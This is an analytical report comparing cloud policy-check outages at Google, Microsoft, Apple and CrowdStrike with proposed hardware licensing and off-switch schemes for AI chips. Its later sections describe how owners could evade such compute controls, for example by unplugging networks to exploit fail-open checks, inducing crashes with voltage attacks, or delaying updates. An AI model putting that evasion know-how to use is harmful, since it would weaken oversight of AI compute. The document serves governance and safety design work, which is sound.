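On 1 September, a work order left out the stages Google had planned for a router upgrade in Iowa. Google had intended to upgrade redundant routers one at a time over several days, checking the network after each, but a mistake in the manual process gave the technician the complete list at once. All the affected fibers were unplugged within 13 minutes. Google had automated the order of most common regional network upgrades in 2025, but had not finished doing the same for upgrades within a single zone.

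The same incident produced another herd effect. Cloud Run and App Engine, which run customers' programs, moved work away from the damaged cluster. When the cluster returned, so many programs started at once that they overwhelmed the internal file servers, and engineers had to add emergency capacity. Backoff between retries might not have prevented this, since the load came from new programs starting. But Google still had services that could not absorb a mass restart 15 months after it had promised an audit of backoff.

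Google took longer to post public notices in all six incidents than in June 2025, when it took about an hour and blamed the delay on the loss of its status page. It may have contacted affected customers privately first, and some disruptions were small at the start, but the feed contains no sign of faster public warnings. Regional incidents can't show whether the status page would now survive a worldwide outage.

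Four months without a global policy outage is also weak evidence that the repairs worked. Multi-region quota or permission outages had been happening about once a year, so a gap that long would be common even without repairs.

### The Azure gateways that could not get their settings

On 30 September 2026, a failure spread across at least 33 Azure regions. Microsoft had paused operating system updates for a group of network gateways. When the pause expired, many updates resumed at nearly the same time, and the restarting gateways all requested their settings from the control plane. An earlier software change had made each request slower to process, and the control plane could not keep up.

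The existing traffic limits did not protect the service. Microsoft normally releases such updates in stages, but a pause in releases had created a backlog, which then went out faster than intended. Google's freeze on policy changes carried a similar risk if staff released the postponed changes together.

The affected ExpressRoute gateways had reconnected by 22:36 UTC using their stored last known good settings. The control plane did not recover fully until 02:15, more than three and a half hours later. Without the stored settings, some customers might have remained disconnected until then.

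Microsoft did not explain why the gateways waited about 30 minutes before using the old settings. A wait can be useful if stale routes might send traffic to the wrong place, but 30 minutes is a long time for a company to lose its connection to the cloud. None of the repairs Microsoft listed would shorten the wait. They include resuming paused updates in stages, due by October 2026, and better protection against overload, due by June 2027.

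### Whether a broken check should admit requests

*When Red Buttons Arent Enough* (Congdon, 2025) supported Google's plan to isolate the parts of Service Control and let them fail open, as long as this is done in a "well-considered" way. The condition matters because Google did not specify which checks would fail open. Service Control takes part in both quota checks and authorization, and skipping a quota check has very different consequences from skipping authorization.

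Let *q* be the share of requests that a working check would refuse, *h* the average harm from admitting one of them, and *c* the cost of refusing a legitimate request. Failing open does less harm than failing closed if

*q* × *h* < (1 − *q*) × *c*.

If refusing a legitimate request costs the operator $1 and allowing a request over quota costs $10, failing open is cheaper as long as fewer than 1 in 11 requests should be refused. If allowing an unauthorized request exposes files worth $1 million, that threshold falls to about one in a million. These figures are invented, but operators usually fail open on quotas and closed on permissions because of this difference in scale.

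The share of bad requests can also rise during the outage. Once attackers learn that a check is off, they can send more of the requests it would have stopped. They may also try to crash the check themselves. This is a serious objection to failing open on permissions, and it applies to quotas too, because a thief with a stolen account could start thousands of machines. Some quotas also protect the platform from overload, so removing them during a surge could cause a second failure. A crude fixed cap that each server enforces on its own would limit both risks.

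Cloudflare argued in its December plan that its network should have failed open when bot detection failed in November, letting traffic through with a passable score instead of dropping it. Websites would have detected bots less accurately but stayed online. The argument is persuasive for a filter with other defenses behind it, but much less so for Access, Cloudflare's product for controlling employees' logins, where failing open could let a stranger into a company's internal applications.

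For software that checks both quotas and permissions, isolating the two functions has to come first. If they had run as separate programs, the blank fields of June 2025 might have put only the quota checker into a crash loop while authorization continued. They would also need separate databases, because restarting quota checkers could otherwise overload the database that the permission checker reads.

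### Continuing on old rules or old answers

An operator can often avoid the choice by using older data. Cloudflare now prefers this approach, which it calls "fail stale". If its bot-detection software receives a file it cannot read, the software should keep using the previous file and let traffic through unscored only if no previous file is available.

A policy checker that crashes needs a way to identify the rules that caused the crash. Before loading new rules, it could record on disk that it is trying them, then erase the record after running on them successfully for a while. If it restarts and finds the record, it loads the previous rules. With this safeguard, each copy of Service Control might have crashed once in June 2025 instead of repeatedly, although restarting all the copies together could still have strained the database.

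This method fails if the fault appears after the trial period. Azure Front Door had already saved its harmful settings as the last known good version when its servers began to crash, so an operator should keep several older versions. The method also does nothing about rules that are wrong but cause no crash. Old quota limits are safe to use only with current usage counts, because a frozen count would let a customer keep adding machines without reaching the limit.

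When a service uses old permissions, revoked access may also remain in force, a risk Google accepted in March 2020. An expiry time limits this risk because once it passes, the service must obtain fresh rules or refuse requests.

Services can also store individual decisions, such as permission for Bob to read a certain file. This exposes less, because a stored decision covers only a request the checker has already approved, but it doesn't help with new requests. The expiry time determines how long a service can keep working without the checker and how long a revoked permission may remain usable. The table applies three policies to a 160-minute outage, the length of the June 2025 disruption in Iowa. The second row assumes that the ages of the stored decisions were evenly spread when the checker failed.

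| How long a decision stays valid | Decisions still usable after 160 minutes | Longest delay in revoking access on a normal day | Longest delay during an outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | None | 1 minute | 1 minute |
| 4 hours | One third | 4 hours | 4 hours |
| 1 minute, extended to 4 hours if the checker fails | All | 1 minute | 4 hours |

The third policy is the best compromise for most services, and it resembles Google's advice on reusing results. For especially sensitive operations, such as deleting a company's data, an operator might choose the first. The extension works only if the service can distinguish a broken checker from a genuine refusal. If the checker is running on wrong data and returns "permission denied", the service will treat that as a genuine refusal and drop the old approval.

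Cached answers create a new danger if many disappear at once. On 29 September 2026, a planned software deployment in Azure's Sweden Central region cleared the caches of a program that looks up customers' account information for AI services. Two defects made most later lookups skip the cache as well, and traffic to the system behind it rose to about 20 times normal. That system ran out of network connections. Its health checks required a working database connection, so they restarted one copy of the system after another, leaving fewer to handle the load. Customers had errors and delays for almost six hours, until engineers removed that requirement.

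Azure's OpenAI service in the same region had already failed twice in January, when unusually large cache entries refreshed too often and overloaded the system behind the cache. Microsoft added memory and more copies of the service, and planned to limit the refresh load by February. The September failure also affected the system behind the cache, but had a different cause. Among other repairs, Microsoft then promised to limit incoming traffic by October, which would protect that system regardless of why the cached answers had disappeared.

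## What the outages show about rule checks on fleets of AI chips

Under the proposals for rule checks on AI chips, an accelerator would stop or slow down unless it ran current rules or held a license that a central authority periodically renews. The authority would face the same problems with bad, old and missing data as a cloud operator. But the machines would belong to other people, some of whom might want the check to fail.

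### Designs for chips that obey updated rules

In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose sealing each accelerator in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor, which everything going to or from the accelerator passes through. This processor could prove facts to outsiders, such as how much computing went into a model, without revealing the model. It could also enforce rules, such as a cap on the size of a training run. To keep the rules current, it could block the accelerator unless the owner regularly installs new firmware, the low-level software that runs a device. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring this every three months, though later updates could change the interval.

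A companion report, *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), describes the update process. The processor accepts an update only if at least *k* of *n* named parties have signed it, so no single government can impose rules alone. Owners may fetch updates through any channel, which suits chips that have no internet connection. But an owner could simply decline to install a stricter rule. Petrie and Aarne's answer is a periodic license that also specifies the oldest version the chip may run:

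```
if time_since_last_license > limit
   or license.minimum_version > installed_version:
    block the accelerator
```

Licenses can also work without a guarantee processor. Petrie (2024), in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls Using A Firmware-Based Design*, outlines a version that a manufacturer could deliver to existing chips as a firmware update. Each license is a small signed file that grants one chip a number of clock cycles. Petrie's example grants 10¹⁵, or about a week of work at 1.7 billion cycles per second. The chip accepts a license only if all of these conditions hold:

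```
device ID   = this chip's ID
license ID  > highest license ID used so far
allowance   is reasonable (for example, not negative)
signature   matches the regulator's key
```

The chip then counts down its allowance and halts at zero until it gets another license.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building the check into the chip's circuitry. Thousands of small "security blocks" each control a piece of logic that the chip needs, and each keeps its own allowance, which starts at zero whenever the chip is powered on. This works as a deadman's switch, since the chip stops when approval is missing. The paper points out that an order to stop would be less reliable because the owner controls what reaches the device and could block it.

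### What exists in December 2026

No accelerator on the market is known to need such permission to run. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a survey of possible mechanisms, describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. Some of the needed parts exist. Nvidia's H100 checks that its firmware is genuine and can refuse old versions, according to a product document that Petrie quotes. Dorsey (2026), in *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, mentions H100 demonstrations of a method that estimates a chip's location from the delay in its replies.

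Petrie and Aarne wanted guarantee processors ready for large data centers by 2027. They estimated that new accelerators with the hardware built in would take 3.7 to 7.9 years from the start of work to displace older chips in frontier AI development. Adding parts to existing designs could be faster.

The closest measure in American law is the Chip Security Act, a bill that aims to stop smuggling. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (2026). Under the committee's text, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), exported chips would need, within a year of enactment, a "chip security mechanism" that can reveal whether someone has diverted them to a forbidden destination. The mechanism may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical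 measure, and periodic on-site audits count, so the government could implement the law without changing the chips.

The bill is not yet law. According to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott agreed on 3 December to attach it and two other chip bills to the annual defense bill, the last approval the plan needed. As of the next day, congressional leaders had not yet released the full text.

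The passage Rehman quotes requires a way to detect diversion, but not to turn chips off. If a location service built to meet that requirement failed, officials would lose track of some chips for a while, but the chips would presumably keep working.

Nvidia opposes mandatory off-switches. Its *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* argues that they "create single points of failure" that hackers and hostile states could exploit, and contrasts them with optional software that customers control. In December 2025, Nvidia announced one such tool, which lets customers monitor their chips across data centers. Nvidia's trade association called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says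 Nvidia's staff privately told him the company could meet them.

Nvidia's complaint about secret backdoors doesn't apply to the flexHEG design, which would be open-source and open to audit. Its complaint about single points of failure is stronger, and the cloud outages support it. Nvidia writes about attackers, but an operator can also cause such a failure by mistake, as Google did when one defective record took down its policy checks in every region.

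### How far the cloud comparison goes

Petrie and Aarne compare their update process to signed firmware on consumer devices, and Nvidia compares off-switches to the Clipper chip, a 1990s American encryption chip with built-in government access. One has to look at the designs to judge whether cloud policy services are a closer analogue.

| Feature | Cloud policy-checking service | Chips under the proposals | Match |
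|---|---|---|---|
| Author of the rules | One operator | A regulator, or several states signing together | Fair |
| Points of enforcement | Many copies in every region | Every accelerator or server | Close |
| Form of the rules | Records that software reads | Signed firmware, settings and licenses | Close |
| Shared code | The same program in every region | Ideally one standard design | Close |
| Latent bugs | Several known cases | Likely, but no fleet exists to reveal them | Probable |
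| Speed of spread | Often seconds | From minutes to months, depending on owners and license dates | Poor |
| Contact with the center | Constant | Occasional | Poor |
| Holder of the machines | The operator | Many owners, some perhaps hostile | Poor |
| Repair | Remote, by the operator | Through each owner, with new signatures | Poor |

Rule checks on AI chips most resemble these cloud services in how one wrong value could reach many checkers. Petrie and Aarne's licenses, for example, include a minimum firmware version number. If the newest firmware is version 13 and someone enters 31 as the minimum, every accelerator that loads the new license will stop, and its owner can't fix this by updating, because version 31 doesn't exist. The license would still have a valid format and genuine signatures. As at Google in June 2025, a small piece of data sent separately could stop code that engineers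 had tested carefully.

License numbers carry a similar risk. Suppose a regulator's program issues license 9,000,000 to a chip instead of license 9,000. The chip will then reject 9,001 as too low. The regulator can continue from 9,000,001, but if the mistaken number was the largest the field can hold, no later license will work. Petrie suggests recording used licenses in memory whose bits can change only once so that owners can't reset the record, but then the regulator couldn't reset it either.

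*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes the closest equivalent of a cloud quota, an adjustable cap on how many other chips each chip may communicate with. A chip would cut connections if an authority lowered its cap. If someone entered a cap of 8 instead of 80,000, a training cluster would break up even though every chip was working as designed.

These three examples are inferences from the designs. Petrie's lists of threats cover attackers, such as someone who steals or destroys the signing keys, but not an authority that signs a faulty update by mistake. Requiring several signatures would help only if the signers tested the update separately, because signers who relied on the same test could all approve the same fault.

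Licenses could also slow the spread of a mistake. If 100,000 accelerators have 30-day licenses that expire at evenly spread times, about 139 renew each hour, and a wrong version number stops only those. If all the licenses expire on the first of the month, the same mistake stops the whole fleet within a day. Shared expiry dates also caused problems for Microsoft's government and Chinese clouds in December 2025. An authority could avoid shared dates by assigning them at random.

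### What changes when other people own the machines

Google's engineers could see Service Control crashing on their own monitors, but a chip authority might first learn of a fault from customer complaints, because FlexHEG would let owners keep their work private and some chips would have no network connection. Even with its own monitoring, Microsoft took hours to stop its faulty storage job in February 2026. A chip authority would probably need owners to send automatic crash reports that reveal nothing about their work.

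Staged rollouts also create a political problem. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) warns that a state could delay an update until others had installed it, and would then be the only one able to break the new rules. A staged rollout builds in this delay, so it gives everyone in the last stage the same advantage. States would probably accept it only if each had a share of its chips in every stage, or if the delay was too short to matter.

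Cloud engineers often end an outage by restoring the last known good policy, but chips that must resist evasion may reject that repair. Under rollback protection, a chip stores the lowest firmware version it may run, and this number can only rise, so that an owner cannot escape a new rule by reinstalling older firmware. If a faulty update has already raised the number, the authority has to reissue the old rules under a higher version number, collect the signatures again and get the file to every owner.

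*International Security Applications* describes a scheme in which all approving states must sign a new version, but a smaller group can extend the current one. This protects the fleet when negotiations stall, but not when the current version is faulty. It might be better for each chip to raise its stored number only after the new version has run without trouble for a day, though an owner could keep using the old rules during that day.

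The enclosure could respond to tampering by blowing tiny fuses that permanently disable the accelerator, so a false alarm would destroy a working chip. Petrie and Aarne therefore list keeping false alarms rare among their design goals. A bad rule should not be able to set off this response, because Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper circuits separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger them remotely.

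AI chips would contact a central service much less often than cloud systems do. Petrie's off-switch paper gives an example of a million chips with 1,000 security blocks per chip and two licenses per block per day. That is about 23,000 licenses a second, less than 1% of the peak rate of permission checks in Google's Zanzibar.

However, demand for licenses would spike above the average if many chips restarted at once. Each block's allowance returns to zero when the power goes off, and in the main design each license must match a random number that the block has just generated, so owners can't store licenses in advance. If a power cut restarts 100,000 of these chips, they will need 100 million licenses before they can all work again. A licensing service that can issue only 23,000 a second would take 72 minutes, even if it served nobody else. The service would need spare capacity, or a way to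 approve many blocks with one signature.

### Apple in 2020 and CrowdStrike in 2024

Two other systems have already checked central rules on machines that the rule maker didn't own. When a user opens an app on a Mac, the computer may ask an Apple server whether the developer's certificate is still valid. On 12 November 2020, the day Apple released a new version of macOS, that server became very slow. The check failed open when a Mac couldn't reach the server, so Macs without an internet connection skipped it. Connected Macs waited for a reply, and apps took minutes to open or froze. Apple later promised stronger protection against server failures.

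The Mac's check with the server is like a chip needing a license before it starts a job. Some users blocked the server's address on their own computers, which let apps open normally. That was a sensible repair for a Mac owner, but it matters even more for chips because someone with a smuggled accelerator could use the same method to evade the rules.

The CrowdStrike outage is the better precedent for a malformed rule. CrowdStrike's security program runs deep inside Windows and reads frequently updated data files that describe suspicious behavior. On 19 July 2024 the company sent customers a file with a rule that used 21 input values, but the program supplied only 20. The mismatch had been in released code for months without causing trouble because earlier rules ignored the 21st value. The new rule made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows, often again after every restart.

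CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate. Many were stuck in a crash loop and couldn't download the correction, so staff had to start them in recovery mode and delete the file by hand. Ten days later, CrowdStrike said about 99% of its Windows installations were back online.

CrowdStrike's outage is a closer analogue than any cloud outage for a bad rule that crashes the checker, because the machines belonged to many customers and needed local repair. Apple's outage is closer for a licensing server that stops responding. Cloud policy services remain the best source on wrong quotas, shared copies of policy data and overload during recovery. They are not the closest analogue overall, because Google could switch off the faulty check everywhere from its own systems, and recovery would be harder for a chip fleet.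 The fleet's owners might have an even harder time than CrowdStrike's customers, who could delete the bad file, because a chip that let its owner delete a bad rule would also let the owner delete a valid one.

### A bad rule sent to 100,000 accelerators

An example with invented numbers shows how much the effect of a faulty rule depends on how it is delivered and when checks happen. Suppose an authority sends out a rule with a blank limit. The guarantee processor crashes when it applies the rule and then blocks its accelerator. Each job lasts 20 hours and start times are evenly spread, so 5% of the accelerators begin a new job every hour. The authority notices the fault when 500 accelerators have stopped, and it withdraws the rule an hour later. Under staged delivery, it sends the rule to 1,000 accelerators first and waits a day before sending it to more.

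| Delivery | When chips apply the rule | Time until 500 have stopped | Stopped when the authority withdraws the rule | Chips that received the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | Continuously | At once | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Immediate | At the start of a job | 6 minutes | 5,500 | 100,000 |
| Staged | Continuously | At once | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Staged | At the start of a job | 10 hours | 550 | 1,000 |

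If accelerators run the check only when a job starts, most of the fleet (the other 94,500 accelerators) keeps working even under immediate delivery, as running machines did at Google in June 2025. Their owners then have up to 19 hours to install a correction before the next check.

The same delay makes the fault harder to see. In the first group, only 50 accelerators stop each hour, and owners could mistake these stops for ordinary hardware failures. If the authority waited six hours instead of a day and then sent the rule to 9,000 more, the 500th accelerator would stop after 6 hours and 24 minutes. By the time the authority withdrew the rule, 1,000 accelerators would have stopped and 10,000 would have the bad rule. The wait between stages should therefore be longer than most jobs.

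It also matters which accelerators are in the first 1,000, because a large training run usually needs all its accelerators at once. If the authority picked 1% of the fleet at random, a run on 20,000 accelerators would contain about 200 of the chosen ones, and with continuous checks the whole run would stop. Choosing complete clusters would confine the damage to a few owners.

Repair could take longer than the withdrawal. If the crashed processors can still load a signed update, owners might fix them remotely within hours. If a technician has to spend 20 minutes on each eight-accelerator server, repairing 100,000 accelerators would take about 4,200 hours of work, or 42 hours for a team of 100. The same team could repair the 1,000 accelerators in the first stage in 25 minutes.

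The table leaves out a drawback of job-start checks, which is that a three-month training run would be exempt from any new rule until it ended. An AI regulator would most want to control such long runs. Petrie's allowances are a compromise in which the chip counts its work continuously but contacts the authority only when it needs a new allowance. An authority could combine this with staged delivery, so that no run continued under the old rules for longer than one license lasts.

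### Why failing open rewards an evader

If a chip's license check failed open, as Google promised Service Control would, the chip's owner would have a reason to break the check. From the chip, an outage of the licensing service cannot be distinguished from an unplugged network cable. If the chip runs without a license during an outage, a smuggler can escape the rules just by unplugging the cable. If it runs freely after a crash, an owner can try to cause one with a malformed file or by briefly disturbing the chip's voltage.

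The proposals therefore fail closed. Petrie even suggests that a block that detects such a voltage attack cancel its remaining allowance. But voltage fluctuations, like defective rules, can have innocent causes, so a design that is harder to evade will also stop more legitimate work by accident.

Longer licenses reduce this conflict when the licensing service is unreachable. If chips renew their licenses at the last moment, a three-hour outage will stop 12,500 of 100,000 accelerators with one-day licenses but only about 417 with 30-day licenses. If they renew halfway through the license period, the outage will stop none of them. Petrie recommends licenses that last for days, partly for this reason. A stolen chip will also keep working for days after the authority refuses to renew its license, but the thief can't extend that time by causing more failures. Longer licenses don't help against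 a bad rule that a chip has already installed.

Failing closed creates an incentive to disable other people's chips. An attacker who destroyed every copy of the signing keys would leave all the chips permanently useless. To guard against this, Petrie proposes keeping encrypted backups in several places. *International Security Applications* describes a state that secretly frees its own chips from the rules and then refuses to sign updates, so that everyone else's chips lock. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* presents this kind of leverage as the main objection to remote shutdown, ahead of any technical difficulty.

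A restricted mode could reduce both incentives. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes that a missed check-in should limit what a chip can do instead of shutting it down at once. *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) favors graded slowing because a complete shutdown also disrupts harmless work on the same system. Petrie and colleagues suggest permanent baseline rules that would allow small clusters and certain approved programs. A hospital with a few accelerators could then work through an outage, though a large, lawful training run would still stop. Someone who broke the check on purpose would gain only small-scale computing.

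The baseline would need to be a separate, very simple program. If it ran inside the guarantee processor's main software, a bad rule could put both into the same crash loop. The baseline would also have to be nearly free of bugs from the start because, as Petrie and Aarne note, an authority could not repair it later without the owners' cooperation.
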